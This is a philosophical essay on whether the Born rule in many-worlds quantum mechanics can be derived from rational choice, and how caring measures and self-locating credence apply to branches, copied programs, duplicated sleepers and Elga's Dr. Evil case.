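Only the Born weights give the same value in both columns. An agent who weights all successors equally, whom Greaves calls an Egalitarian, accepts the equal-branch step but rejects this one, as does an agent who adds up her successors' winnings.

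Wallace admits that indifference to branching is "far from obvious", since wanting as many successors as possible does not seem unreasonable. His practical reply is that an agent who wanted this would have to keep track of countless radioactive decays that she could never notice. His better reply is that quantum mechanics does not define the number of successors, so an Egalitarian has nothing definite to count. Decoherence has no sharp boundary, so a description with 100 branches can be replaced by a finer one with 10,000. Wallace sees no reason to expect even the ratio of up branches to down branches to stay roughly the same when this happens, although the total weight of the up branches does.

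Simon Saunders has revived branch counting by dividing the quantum state into branches of equal amplitude. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) calls this a step in the right direction but says it doesn't reduce probability to something else. Saunders's method also doesn't help an Egalitarian, because the amplitudes determine what counts as one branch.

Branch counting fails, which removes the main rival to the Born rule but does not prove Measurement Neutrality. In the many-worlds interpretation, a measurement is a physical process like any other, and Greaves sees no reason why two different processes must be equally good just because both count as measurements of the same thing. She would rather accept the Born rule as nearly basic, on the grounds that Egalitarianism is incoherent and other systematic rivals are extremely hard to construct.

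Wallace later published a more rigorous version, *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (2009). *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008), a critique evidently extended after the proof appeared, lists its assumptions as four axioms about which acts are available, two general principles of rationality and four principles specific to many worlds. The assumptions no longer include squared amplitudes, but the critic replies that Wallace has shown only what his assumptions imply, and that the real question is whether to grant them. In *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018), Mandolesi examined the axioms after checking the proof for formal errors, and he denies that the proof shows betting by the Born rule to be rational.

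### Caring by weight

Greaves reads the Born weights as a caring measure, meaning how much Alice cares about each of her successors, so Alice can bet by them without being uncertain of anything. Before a quantum measurement, she considers every successor because all of them will be real and she cares about them all, whereas in an ordinary gamble she does so because she does not know which one will be real. Greaves suggests thinking of a heavier branch as containing more of Alice's future, though the people on it are no more real than those on lighter branches.

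She concedes that an agent could consistently ignore the weights. But a person could also consistently ignore his own future, and we do not usually conclude from this that self-interest is arbitrary. She also cites David Papineau's argument that nobody has a good justification for following ordinary objective probabilities either, so demanding one for the weights would be a double standard.

A caring measure is part of an agent's goals, so the Deutsch and Wallace proof would show that the weights are more than a preference only if every rational agent had to share that goal.

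Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions*, denies that rationality can require an agent to follow the Born rule. If many worlds is true, all the branches are real, and an agent can have preferences about the whole collection. One way to rank such collections is by the weighted sum of the value of what happens on each branch. An agent who ranks them differently would be irrational to follow the Born rule, because she would be acting against her own preferences.

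Price illustrates this with an imagined shark attack at Bondi Beach, in which he loses his right leg. Surgeons offer to grow a replacement by copying his left one, and he is happy to accept the operation's small risks. Then he learns that the clinic will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up in another ward without a right leg. He is now much less happy, and hearing that the other ward is on a branch with very low weight does not help. In an ordinary gamble, we discount an unlikely victim because we are confident that he will never exist, but the victim on a low-weight branch does exist.

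Even the mildest axioms can be challenged in this way. Under Dominance, a future gets better if one more branch receives a reward and nothing else changes. Price describes a parent who can leave either $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. The second will makes no child worse off, but many people would reject it as unfair. Wallace reports a different objection from Adam Elga, that someone who would rather be a physicist than a musician might still prefer having successors of both kinds to having only physicists. Wallace does not share this intuition, and thinks the cases that do threaten Dominance are too contrived to affect everyday decisions.

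Greaves has replied that the children are different people, whereas Alice's successors are all Alice. Price answers that decision theory has never depended on whether the agent herself benefits. It applies to whatever she cares about now, which may be the happiness of a child she will not live to see.

Price seems to be right that rationality does not require Alice to care about her successors in proportion to their branch weights. She could consistently refuse the ticket because she will not put any successor $45 in debt for the sake of modest gains to others. She does not need to count branches to apply this principle, so the argument against Egalitarianism does not apply to her. But Price admits that such principles are far from a complete policy. Caring by weight may still be a sensible way to live in a branching world, even if nobody can prove that it is compulsory.

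### Uncertainty after the split

Sebens and Carroll (2015), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, start from credences instead of preferences. They agree with Greaves that there may be nothing to be uncertain about before the branches separate. But branches separate in less than 10⁻²⁰ seconds, while a thought takes tens of milliseconds, so each successor always exists for a short time before it knows the result.

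Their main premise is the Epistemic Separability Principle. Roughly, it says that Alice's credence about her relation to a detector should depend only on the state of Alice and that detector, and not on what happens elsewhere. Suppose two branches have equal weights. One display shows "up" or "down", and another shows a heart with up and a diamond with down. Now rewire the second display so that the heart goes with down. Considered together with the first display alone, Alice is in the same state as before, so her credence in "down" must not change. The same is true of Alice and the second display, so her credence in the heart must not change either. If P is her credence before the rewiring and P′ her credence after it, then

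P(up) = P(heart) = P′(heart) = P′(down) = P(down),

and each must be one half.

For weights of 1/3 and 2/3, Sebens and Carroll let the surroundings divide the heavier branch into two equal branches, then apply similar swaps to the resulting three. The division happens outside Alice and her detector, so by the separability principle it cannot affect her credence in the result. The principle thus replaces indifference to branching. They support it with a case in which Alice's device has measured one particle, with equal weights for up and down, and Bob's device then measures another particle on the up branch only. If Alice counted branches, her credence in down would fall from 1/2 to 1/3, although nothing had happened to her or her detector. Sebens and Carroll find this unreasonable, though they describe their principle as well motivated and not beyond doubt.

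Alice still has to choose before the measurement. In Sebens and Carroll's example, a bet costs $20 and pays $50 if the first result is down. During the uncertain period, each successor values it at 0.5 × $30 − 0.5 × $20 = $5 and will wish that Alice had bought it. Sebens and Carroll acknowledge that someone still has to show why her earlier choice should follow these later wishes, and that the argument assumes selfish successors. If the successors cared about their average wealth, the bet would be a bad one even though their credences were the same, because after Bob's measurement there would be two losers and one winner, with an average result of ($30 − $20 − $20)/3, a loss of about $3.33.

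### The dispute in 2026

The derivations remain controversial. *An Introduction to the Foundations and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2026) describes the foundations of many worlds as a subject of active debate. Adlam and Barandes think the project cannot succeed in any form. They argue that an Everettian must postulate the Born rule, deduce it or infer it from experience, and that the structure of the interpretation rules out all three. They object to the decision-theoretic proofs by asking why an agent should be rational in the recommended sense. The natural answer is that she will probably do better, but this relies on the notion of probability that the proof was supposed to supply. On some branches, people who ignore every rule of good sense prosper all their lives, and without a prior notion of probability nobody can dismiss those branches as unlikely.

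Wallace replies to philosophical objections of this general kind that no alternative reproduces the full empirical success of quantum mechanics, and that philosophers should revise their ideas about probability to fit the theory. His argument is a reason to believe that the branches exist, but it does not show that a rational agent must care about them in proportion to their weights.

*Does Probability Require a Single History?* (2026) defends the simplest option, which is to add the Born rule as an explicit postulate. Theories in which a measurement has only one result also postulate a law of chance, and physicists test the law and the theory together against their records. The paper argues that an Everettian can do the same without any process that selects one result. This option gives up on deriving the weights from rational choice.

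### Copies without amplitudes

When an operator copies a program into a green room and a blue room, the copies have no amplitudes relative to each other. The simplest model in Wallace's 2005 paper fits this case well because it describes a universe that splits into copies without assigning them weights. The erasure argument still gives two copies equal weights. But the weights conflict if the operator copies the green-room machine again before the cameras come on. If the second copying doesn't affect the weights from the first, green should keep its weight of 1/2. But the operator could have produced the same three machines in a single step, and then each would get 1/3, giving green a total of 2/3. Wallace concludes from a case like this that no strategy satisfies his axioms in such a universe.

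That conclusion seems too strong for a program that knows the operator's plan. The symmetry argument applies only to two copies with matching futures, and here only one of them will be copied again. The program can therefore count the final machines and give green 2/3 from the start. But later copying then affects how much an earlier copy counts, so the program has no answer if the copying never ends.

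Quantum weights avoid this problem because the parts of a divided branch share its weight. The operator could imitate this by labelling the copies 0.8 and 0.2, and splitting the number whenever a copy divides. But Wallace objects to weights that are mere labels. If a meter showed each successor its weight, the reading would not affect anything the successor hopes for or fears, so he asks why the agent should have cared about it beforehand. He thinks quantum mechanics escapes the objection because there is no finest division into branches, and so no individual branch whose weight a meter could show. The objection does apply to copies on a computer, because they are individuals.

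The best defence of indifference to branching fails for the same reason. An operator can usually list the running copies, so a program that cares about their number cares about something definite. An agent who adds up her successors' winnings and one who averages them disagree about whether two copies in the green room matter twice as much as one. An axiom that says extra copies make no difference would assume an answer to that question.

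Sebens and Carroll's account also covers classical copies, but it treats them differently from branches. They strengthen their principle so that a system's position in space and time is also irrelevant, and from this they derive equal credences for physically identical copies on one branch. Their general rule sets each observer's credence to the weight of its branch divided by the sum of these weights over all observers. Suppose a quantum measurement has two equally weighted results, and the operator makes a second copy of the program only if the result is up. Each of the three copies then has a weight of 1/2 and a credence of 1/3, so the credence in up is 2/3. If a second quantum measurement splits the up branch instead, the three copies have weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the credence in up stays at 1/2.

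The two arguments about preferences carry over more easily to computational copies. Greaves notes that her case against uncertainty applies equally to someone whose brain is surgically divided, and Price's objection does not depend on amplitudes. A program can care about its successors unequally, but it has no physical quantity like the Born weight to make one way of caring look less arbitrary than the others.

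One could still postulate a measure over copies, as an Everettian can postulate the Born rule, and let each copy test it against its own records. But the Born rule was already part of a successful theory, supported by a century of experiments. A law that assigned the green copy a measure of 0.8 would add nothing to an engineer's account of what the machines do. Adlam and Barandes expect their argument to apply to self-locating probabilities in general, including those used to support the hypothesis that we live in a simulation. If they are right, postulating a measure would be no better justified for copies than they think it is for branches.

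## Two universes, five sleepers and the argument that the measure records preferences

A measure that nobody could derive or test would still matter if agents had to bet by it to be sensible. Wei Dai, a programmer and cryptographer, doubted that a sensible agent would have to. In *relevance of the real measure* (Dai 2001), a post to a mailing list about theories on which every possible universe exists, he supposed that only two universes are possible, A with measure 0.9 and B with measure 0.1. Both are deterministic, and they share the same history until time T, when an experiment gives the result "a" in A and "b" in B. Before T, somebody offers you a $10 bet on "a" at even odds. If you accept, you gain $10 in A and lose $10 in B.

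If the measure is treated as a probability, the bet is worth 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $10 = $8, so the standard advice is to take it. Dai objected that this assumes you care more about universes with greater measure. Someone who cared only about B would refuse. He thought refusing could be rational even if A had a measure of 1 and B a measure of 0, because B would still have some sort of Platonic existence and you could still care what happened there. So the measure affects a decision only if it is part of the utility function, and Dai saw no reason why it had to be.

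Hal Finney, another programmer on the list, replied that the theory they were discussing links measure to experience: if some physical system in the multiverse matches your present state of mind, your probability of experiencing what happens to that system next is proportional to its measure. Without this link, the theory would explain nothing about anyone's experience. He compared Dai's agent to a gambler in a single universe who knows that A has a 90 per cent chance, but bets on B because he cares only about what happens if B comes true. Finney allowed that this was rational "in a certain sense", but expected it to turn out badly.

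Dai answered that a utility function should not be about experiences. If it were, everyone would endlessly re-run simulations of their happiest moments. Finney was less sure that this would be a mistake, but he pointed out that someone absorbed in simulations would be vulnerable to unexpected threats. Dai thought this missed the point, because the only reason to guard against the threats would be to fit in more re-runs. He thought people should choose by the effects of their acts on the whole multiverse, including effects they will never observe. Some people already care about effects they won't observe, since they take great trouble over wills and charitable foundations.

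He also thought that evolution made the comparison with the gambler misleading. In a single universe, people who bet on unlikely results die out, along with their utility functions. But with two universes, agents who care only about B do very well in B and badly in A, and the reverse is true of agents who care only about A. Finney accepted that there was some symmetry, but said that each of us is more likely to encounter the high-measure worlds, "because that is what measure means". This begs the question, because the claim that most successful agents bet by the measure already depends on counting agents by measure, which Dai had warned against in his first message. The past could not favour either kind of agent in his example, because the two universes have the same past.

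Finney conceded that a programmer who simulates two worlds with conscious inhabitants cannot give one of them a measure of 0.9 by typing the number into a settings file, because the inhabitants' lives would go on exactly as before. But if she ran one world nine times as often as the other, he thought it plausible that the inhabitants would be more likely to experience that world. Dai replied that the extra runs would not change their lives either, since nobody inside would notice them, and that it was not obvious why the inhabitants should care nine times as much about a world because it was run nine times as often.

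Suppose the programmer runs A on nine computers and B on one, and every inhabitant takes the $10 bet. If each run contains a separate person, the total gain is 9 × $10 − $10 = $80, an average of $8, which matches the expected gain calculated from the measure. If the nine identical runs of A contain only one person who can benefit, the total is $10 − $10 = $0, so there is no reason to take the bet. As with Marchal's nine simulated Moscows, whether to bet depends on how many people stand to gain.

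Dai proposed dropping the objective measure. In his proposal, all possible universes exist, and each agent has weights for how much she cares about each one. A theory of everything would then determine how she should act, given those weights. The Speed Prior is a measure that favours universes a computer can generate quickly. Someone who cared about universes in proportion to it, for example, should act as if large-scale quantum computation were impossible.

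If the agent's goals already include such weights, an objective measure doesn't change any of her choices. Finney's agent instead wants to do well in whatever she herself experiences, so the measure does change her bet. Their dispute therefore depends on whether "what I will experience" adds anything to the list of what happens in each universe.

### Chocolate for a future copy

Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to avoid that question in *Subjective anticipation as a decision process*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. Someone facing copying, merging or amnesia may wonder whether to anticipate being a particular future person. Armstrong would instead ask her how many chocolate bars that person would have to receive before she would give up one now. Her answer might reflect fondness for the copy, but Armstrong thinks people can usually tell a selfish choice from an altruistic one. He suggests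 using a competitive game with chocolate as the prize to bring out the selfish motive. He concludes that subjective anticipation is encoded in the utility function.

Armstrong got the idea from imagining that he was one of two identical copies and that somebody was going to kill one of them. He would certainly give up a chocolate now if the survivor would get two, but he wouldn't do it for a stranger. So he values the survivor's chocolate more than half as much as his own. His choice doesn't show how much of that value comes from expecting to be the survivor and how much from caring about him, but Armstrong argues that no decision requires separating the two.

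A commenter objected that this calls for an unfamiliar kind of utility function. Most people think of their preferences as being about their own futures, such as wanting a high chance of getting chocolate. Armstrong was relying on Dai's updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy by ranking histories of the entire universe. The agent therefore has to decide whether an extra copy with a slightly inferior piece of chocolate makes things better, worse or neither. The commenter thought such a ranking would be easy to reason with but hard to discover by introspection.

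He also thought there must be a fact that the ranking leaves out. If you go through many rounds of copying, you will observe some long-run frequency, even if nobody knows what determines it. That frequency might depend on how thick the computers' silicon is.

Another commenter replied by describing a game. In each round, an experimenter makes two copies of a subject called A and names them B and C. None of the three knows his own name, and each guesses "A" or "not A". The experimenter tells them their names, makes a new copy of each, and gives cake to the new copy of anyone who guessed correctly. He then deletes everyone except A and starts again. A remembers an unbroken series of rounds in which he turned out to be A. If he relies on this record and guesses "A", one copy eats cake in each round, whereas two copies do if he guesses "not A".

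The objector called this cheating, because the experimenter had removed the observers who would have remembered a different frequency. If we put them back, one in three people who learn their name learns that it is "A". But this requires choosing which memories to count and how much weight to give each, and that choice is itself a measure. A subject who wants his copies to eat as much cake as possible can guess "not A" without making that choice.

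In his later paper on anthropic decision theory, Armstrong (2011) argues that a few principles are enough to settle the variants of Sleeping Beauty once the decision problem is fully specified. He extends the theory to non-identical copies because he thinks doing so brings practical gains, and does not claim that it is the ideal decision theory.

### Ninety-one prisoners and a die

By September 2007 Dai was arguing against a position he had devised himself. It combined the universal distribution, which gives more measure to whatever a shorter computer program can produce, with the absolute self-sampling assumption. Under that assumption, an observer should treat her present moment of experience as a random draw from all such moments, weighted by measure. Dai later reposted his objections as *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*.

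In his example, a mad scientist has scanned your brain, destroying it, and holds you prisoner in a computer simulation. You will never escape, but he will support your family if you win a game. He throws a fair ten-sided die, and you have to say whether it landed on 0. If it did, he makes 90 more copies of you before you answer. The copies are identical and deterministic, so they all give the same answer.

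Dai imagines one universe for each face of the die. The universe with a 0 contains 91 copies of him, and the other nine contain one copy each. That is 100 copies in all, so the self-sampling assumption gives a probability of 0.91 that he is in the universe with a 0. Dai would still answer "no", because the scientist would then support his family in nine universes instead of one. The number of copies does not matter to him because it doesn't affect his family.

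Suppose the scientist instead gives a cake to every copy that answers correctly. Answering "yes" now produces 91 cakes and answering "no" produces nine. The die and the copies are the same as before, but the best answer is now "yes" because the goal has changed.

A commenter on the repost defended the figure of 0.91, provided you remember that your family gets paid once per universe, not once per copy. His arithmetic is right. If each of the 91 copies takes credit for 1/91 of what happens to the family, then "yes" is worth 0.91 × 1/91 = 0.01 and "no" is worth 0.09, which restores the ratio of one to nine. But the correction cancels the number of copies, which had raised the credence to 0.91. An agent who forgot the correction would answer "yes" and leave her family without support in nine universes out of ten.

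Dai had separate objections to the universal distribution. It depends on the choice of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. There are infinitely many of these machines, each with its own distribution, and Dai could not imagine what would justify picking one. Computation is also only a small part of mathematics. If structures that no computer can generate might exist, an agent should use a measure that gives them some weight. He tried basing one on the length of a structure's description in set theory, but then he had to choose a set theory, and he could not be sure that every possible structure was a set. He worried that people might build the universal distribution into an AI, which could then never believe in an uncomputable phenomenon, whatever evidence it saw.

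The case of the prisoners convinced him that he could do without an objective measure. If an agent is not a random sample, she doesn't need a distribution that she was drawn from. She needs only weights for the outcomes she can affect, and these can express how much she cares about each. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai goes through other interpretations of probability over possible worlds and finds a difficulty with each. For example, if all worlds are real and a probability is a belief about which one you are in, you start with no reason to favour any of them, yet you cannot give them all equal weight. *Probabilities are not the right concept*, which builds partly on Dai's work, also considers and rejects several definitions.

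### Five sleepers

Dai's examples show that an agent can treat her weights as preferences, but Finney could still say that she ought to treat them as beliefs. Adlam argues that the weights can only be preferences in pure cases of self-locating uncertainty, where all the candidates share one possible world. Someone who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is has only superficial self-locating uncertainty. She woke at one particular time, which her biology determined, and a doctor could wonder about the same thing. The same is true of a driver who wonders whether she is in the slow lane, because earlier turns and traffic determined which lane she is in. Nearly all everyday cases are superficial, so Adlam suspects that people learned their intuitions about self-location from them and should not trust those intuitions in pure cases.

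Writers can easily slip from one kind of uncertainty to the other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom once argued that credences about which copied brain one is need no special non-physical facts. He considered a brain that had recently been in a certain series of states, and asked how likely it was to be the brain labelled "the bookie". Adlam points out that this uncertainty is superficial if only one brain has that history, because an outsider can use the history to pick out the brain and then ask about its label.

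For a pure case, she imagines going to sleep while scientists make five copies of her and destroy the original. They put the copies into comas for a year and randomly assign them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. Each copy receives food in proportion to her number, so their body masses differ greatly by the end of the year. When they wake, each has to bet on her number before she can learn anything about her own mass. They are subjectively identical, so they all make the same bet.

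Suppose a correct guess pays $1. The table gives each bet's share of the maximum score, first when every copy's winnings count equally and then when they count in proportion to her number. The five numbers add up to 18.

| All five bet on | Winners | Equal concern | Concern by number |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1" | 2 | 2/5 | 2/18 |
| "2" | 1 | 1/5 | 2/18 |
| "4" | 1 | 1/5 | 4/18 |
| "10" | 1 | 1/5 | 10/18 |

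If the copies care about all five equally, they should bet on "1", which produces two winners. If they care about each copy in proportion to its number, they should bet on "10", which scores 10/18 against 2/18 for "1". Real bodies would not grow in exact proportion to their food, but a copy who weights its concern by mass should still choose "10" as long as the heaviest copy has more than twice the mass of a copy numbered 1.

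Bostrom defends a credence of 90 per cent in one of his own cases on the grounds that 90 per cent of the people who bet according to it will win. Adlam finds this odd, since people who bet usually want to win themselves and do not care how many others win. No copy can choose a strategy that favours herself over the others, because she does not know which one she is, but it doesn't follow that she has to maximise the total number of winners.

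The general result takes only a line of algebra. Let W(i) be what copy i wins under some strategy, and let cᵢ be how much her winnings count. The goal is to maximise

G = c₁W(1) + c₂W(2) + … + cₙW(n).

Write C for the sum of the weights and let pᵢ = cᵢ/C. The numbers pᵢ add up to one, so they can serve as credences, and the expected winnings calculated with them are

p₁W(1) + p₂W(2) + … + pₙW(n) = G/C.

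Dividing by a positive constant doesn't change the order of the strategies, so the strategy with the highest expected winnings also best achieves the goal.

Any other credences would sometimes lead to the wrong bet. Suppose the sleepers care about each copy in proportion to its number but adopt a credence of one fifth for each. They would accept a deal that gives $1 to a copy numbered 1 and takes 50 cents from the copy numbered 10, because it appears to be worth $0.20 − $0.10 = $0.10. By their own goal, it is worth 1 × $1 − 10 × $0.50 = −$4. The weights can be any non-negative numbers, but negative weights would allow a Dutch book. An agent with weights of 2 and −1, for example, would accept a deal that takes $1 from the first copy and $3 from the second, because it scores −2 + 3 = +1, even though it leaves both copies poorer.

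So once the goal is fixed, the credences add nothing, and they can do harm if the agent uses them as well as the weights. Suppose a bet pays $2 to every copy except number 10, who loses $1. If the sleepers weight their concern for each copy by its number, the bet is worth 2 × (1 + 1 + 2 + 4) − 10 = +6, so they should accept. But if they multiply by the numbers a second time, as credences, they get 2 × (1 + 1 + 4 + 16) − 100 = −56 and refuse.

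Adlam's derivation, like policy choice, compares strategies that all the copies follow together. A causal theorist who considers only the effect of her own bet still needs a credence about which copy is making it, as she did with the charity button. The derivation does not show that this credence plays no role in her decision.

### Weights that are not wants

Adlam adapted the sleepers from an example that the philosopher David Albert used to challenge the Deutsch and Wallace proofs. Albert's agent multiplies the Born weight of each quantum branch by his own body mass on that branch, because there is "more of him" where he is heavier. *Transcript discussion Albert* (2007) records a conference session at which someone asked why mass wasn't just part of the payoff. Albert replied that the man could be offered a choice, with no branching involved, between a button that will certainly make him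 fat and one that will certainly make him thin. If he doesn't mind which one he gets, he has no preference about his mass, so he must be using it as a weight when he bets.

Commenting on Albert's talk, David Papineau drew a related distinction between two kinds of caring. The kind that goes with wanting things is up to each person, while the kind that goes with expecting things is supposed to respond to features of the world. If Papineau is right, calling a measure a matter of concern doesn't show that it is a matter of taste.

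The button test is weaker evidence against Adlam than it seems, because a sleeper can favour her heavier successors over her lighter ones without wanting to be heavy. A mother may likewise give her youngest child's interests priority without wishing her children were younger. The fact that the sleeper's weights respond to the world doesn't count against Adlam either. She would revise them if the scales showed that she had the masses wrong, but no reading could show that she was wrong to weight by mass.

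Wallace has a better objection to weighting by mass. In *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, he points out that Albert's agent wants his successors on good branches to gain mass and those on bad branches to lose it, although none of the successors cares about dieting. The agent would therefore have a motive to hire minders to control what they eat. Wallace thinks nobody could act rationally over time with conflicts like this at every branching. *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* replies that the conflict need not arise if a heavier person has more consciousness, because the successors would then want the same changes in mass as the agent does.

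The five sleepers can avoid the problem more simply if they weight each copy according to her mass at the moment of waking, because nobody then has any reason to interfere with her meals afterwards. Wallace's objection therefore rules out some ways of caring about copies according to their mass, but it does not show that all copies should have equal weight.

### Do ordinary credences survive the argument?

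Adlam's result may also turn the chance of rain into a preference, in which case it would prove too much. Wallace describes the representation theorems of decision theory, which show that if an agent's preferences between bets obey certain axioms, and there are enough bets to choose from, the agent acts as if maximising expected utility for exactly one set of probabilities. The utility function is also unique, apart from its zero and its unit. The probabilities and the utilities are derived from the same choices. The theorems also leave the agent a great deal of freedom. Wallace notes that they allow a credence of 99/100 in heads for a coin that appears to be fair.

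The separation also depends on assuming that a prize is worth the same whatever happens. Suppose Carla will pay up to 80 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it rains. She may think that rain has a probability of 0.8. Or she may give it a probability of 0.5 and value a dollar four times as much on a wet day as on a dry one. In that case, the expected value to her of buying the ticket for q dollars is 0.5 × 4(1 − q) − 0.5q, which is zero when q is 0.8. Her bets fit both descriptions, so they are as ambiguous as the program's bets on the green room.

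Adlam answers by asking what the agent still has to find out once she has settled her goals. If Carla decides that a dollar is worth the same in any weather, she still has to find out how likely rain is, and a barometer will help. This is true even if she cares less about winnings in the distant future, because no discount rate determines whether she should take an umbrella. But if the sleepers decide that a dollar is worth the same to any copy, their best credences are one fifth each, and no instrument could improve on them.

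The contrast is real, but it does not come from the algebra alone. Adlam writes the weather bettor's goal as her winnings in whatever outcome occurs, and the sleepers' goal as a list of weights. A selfish sleeper might object that her goal is "my winnings", which refers to an unknown fact just as the weather bettor's goal does. Adlam replies that if "my" means "belonging to the copy with number 4", there is nothing left to find out. If it only means "belonging to me", nobody can identify the same "me" from one experiment to the next, so no series of trials could show that one set of credences wins her more money than another. Bostrom suggests repeating the experiment and seeing how a given participant fares. But an outsider who could follow that participant through the series could also ask where she is now, and the participant's uncertainty would no longer be pure.

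The selfish sleeper does learn something when she reads her number, but this doesn't settle whether her earlier credences were good. One way to score their accuracy is to take her credence in each of the four possible numbers, square its distance from the truth, and add up the squares. A lower score is better. The table gives the average score for two sets of credences.

| Credences | Average with copies counted equally | Average with copies weighted by number |
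|---|---|---|
| One fifth for each copy | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| In proportion to the numbers | 0.94 | 0.62 |

Each set does better by its own way of averaging. Adlam makes the general point that a method of forming true beliefs has to be good for somebody, and that choosing whom it should be good for already fixes the credences. Rain forecasts are different because a forecaster who says 80 per cent when it rains on half the days has a poor record by anyone's count.

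Her argument therefore depends on the claim that pure uncertainty has no answer available to outsiders. Readers who think there are irreducible facts about who one is can resist her conclusion, but they need to explain how a credence about such facts could be mistaken independently of how one weights the copies. None of the examples from the mailing list or the forum explains this.

Adlam's view may also count some surprisingly ordinary beliefs as preferences. Wallace says that self-locating uncertainty is extremely rare in older physics but would be everywhere in a branching universe, where almost all our beliefs, except those about fundamental physics, would be about our location among the branches. If many worlds is true and Adlam is right, Carla's belief about rain would be largely a pure self-locating one, and would record how much she cares about her wet and dry successors. Whether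 a weather forecast expresses a belief or a preference would then depend on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. Adlam can accept this, since she regards the trouble with probability as a reason to reject many worlds, but someone who believes in many worlds is more likely to reject her distinction.

### Is equal concern a duty?

Adlam relies on the principle that rationality governs how we pursue our goals, not which goals we have. Price's objection to Greaves's caring measure rests on the same principle. But many people think that someone who neglects her own future is irrational. If prudence requires her to care about all her future days, perhaps it also requires her to care equally about all her identical successors.

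*Should Ethics Be Impersonal* (Adams 1989) discusses the self-interest theory, which holds that each person has one supremely rational ultimate aim, that his own life should go as well as possible for him. Parfit rejected that theory but argued that ultimate aims can be irrational. His best-known example is a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except for pain on a future Tuesday, which he never cares about. A sleeper who ignored her even-numbered successors would seem just as arbitrary. Adams finds the general claim persuasive but says that Parfit gives less help in finding criteria for which aims are irrational. Without such criteria, it is hard to say whether caring by mass is like the indifference to Tuesdays or is merely eccentric.

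Some of the apparent counterexamples to equal concern are weak. In *Questioning Self-Location*, Adlam imagines seven duplicates, each with hair a different colour of the rainbow. The one with red hair will die soon after the experiment, so you might prefer a bet that benefits only the other six. A defender of equal concern can accept that bet and say that the red-haired duplicate matters as much as the others, but that money is worth nothing to someone with no time to spend it. The early death then lowers the value of the prize to that duplicate and leaves the weights equal. Caring about successors according to their mass is harder to explain away, because a heavy successor doesn't enjoy a dollar more than a light one.

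Prudence is also a doubtful guide after duplication. Under the self-interest theory, a person should make her life go well, but the sleeper will have five successors with five lives. Wallace argues that a future self is no less me for being one of several. That is a good reason to care about each successor, but it doesn't settle how to trade one off against another. Suppose a bet gives four of the sleepers $10 each and costs the fifth $20. The total gain is $20, so someone who adds up their winnings accepts. Someone who wants the worst-off successor to do as well as possible refuses, although she also treats all five alike. So impartiality between successors does not by itself require her to add up their winnings with equal weights.

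*Has the Born rule been proven?* (2009) defends a less attractive character, an optimist who expects to become one of his descendants and is sure it will be the lucky one. He does not care what the others receive. The paper allows that this may be callous, but points out that people do not usually consider callousness irrational. His confidence is hard to justify, since nothing distinguishes him beforehand from a man who expects to be one of the unlucky ones. But his lack of concern for the others, if it is a fault, looks more like a moral failing than a mistake in reasoning.

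But if prudence does require the sleeper to weight her successors' winnings equally, all prudent agents would agree on one fifth for each copy, and the measure would no longer depend on personal preferences. It would still be unnecessary for guiding their bets, because the duty of equal concern already requires the sleepers to bet on "1".

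## Dr. Evil and his duplicate

*Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (Adam Elga, 2004) describes a man who cares only about himself, to whom a duty of equal concern would mean little. Dr. Evil is safe in a battlestation on the Moon and plans to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force (PDF) sends him a letter saying it has just made a duplicate of him, called Dup, who lives in a replica of the battlestation in the PDF's laboratory. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, so both men are reading the letter now. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the PDF will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows the PDF never lies.

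Dr. Evil could reason that he might be Dup, and that his plans are not worth the risk of torture. Or he could reason that he has always been Dr. Evil, that the PDF cannot reach him, and that he need not care what happens to Dup. Elga thinks only the first argument is correct.

### The selfish calculation

Let q be the reader's credence that he is Dup. Suppose that torture costs its victim T, and that surrender costs the real Dr. Evil S, in the same units. Refusing hurts the reader only if he is Dup, so its expected cost is qT. Surrendering hurts him only if he is Dr. Evil, since Dup has no working battlestation to give up, so its expected cost is (1 − q)S. He should therefore surrender if

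qT > (1 − q)S,

which means that q is above S/(S + T). If T is 100 and S is 30, the threshold is about 0.23.

| Credence in being Dup | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of surrendering | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 27 | Refuse |
| 0.5 | 50 | 15 | Surrender |
| 0.9 | 90 | 3 | Surrender |

His goal in every row is "spare me", and his beliefs about the Moon, the laboratory and the PDF are the same. Only the measure differs, and it changes his choice. *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability* (2020) uses the same example to show how self-locating beliefs explain action: if Dr. Evil doesn't want to be tortured and comes to believe he is the duplicate, he will be motivated to surrender.

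In this case, EDT depends on the credence as much as CDT does. With the charity button, an evidential theorist could ignore the credence because the fund gained or lost from both presses. Here the man reading the message cares only about his own fate, and knowing that the other man will make the same choice doesn't tell him which fate is his.

### Elga's argument for one half

Elga first argues that Dr. Evil should be unsure who he is, comparing him to O'Leary, a man locked in the trunk of his car. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at one o'clock and again at two, and that by two he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes at one, he remembers no earlier waking, but he would remember none at two either, so he shouldn't be sure that it is one o'clock. Similarly, Dr. Evil remembers growing up as a young mastermind, but so does Dup, whose memories are misleading.

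Elga defends a principle of indifference that assigns equal credence to subjectively identical positions, but only within one possible world. He thinks it would be absurd to give equal credence to your ordinary life and to a world in which you are a brain in a vat with the same experiences.

His argument concerns a man called Al. Researchers duplicate Al while he sleeps, and in the morning he and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. In a second version, the researchers also toss a coin during the night, with a 10 per cent chance of heads, and duplicate Al however it lands. The toss does not affect the duplication, so adding it should not change Al's credence that he is Al.

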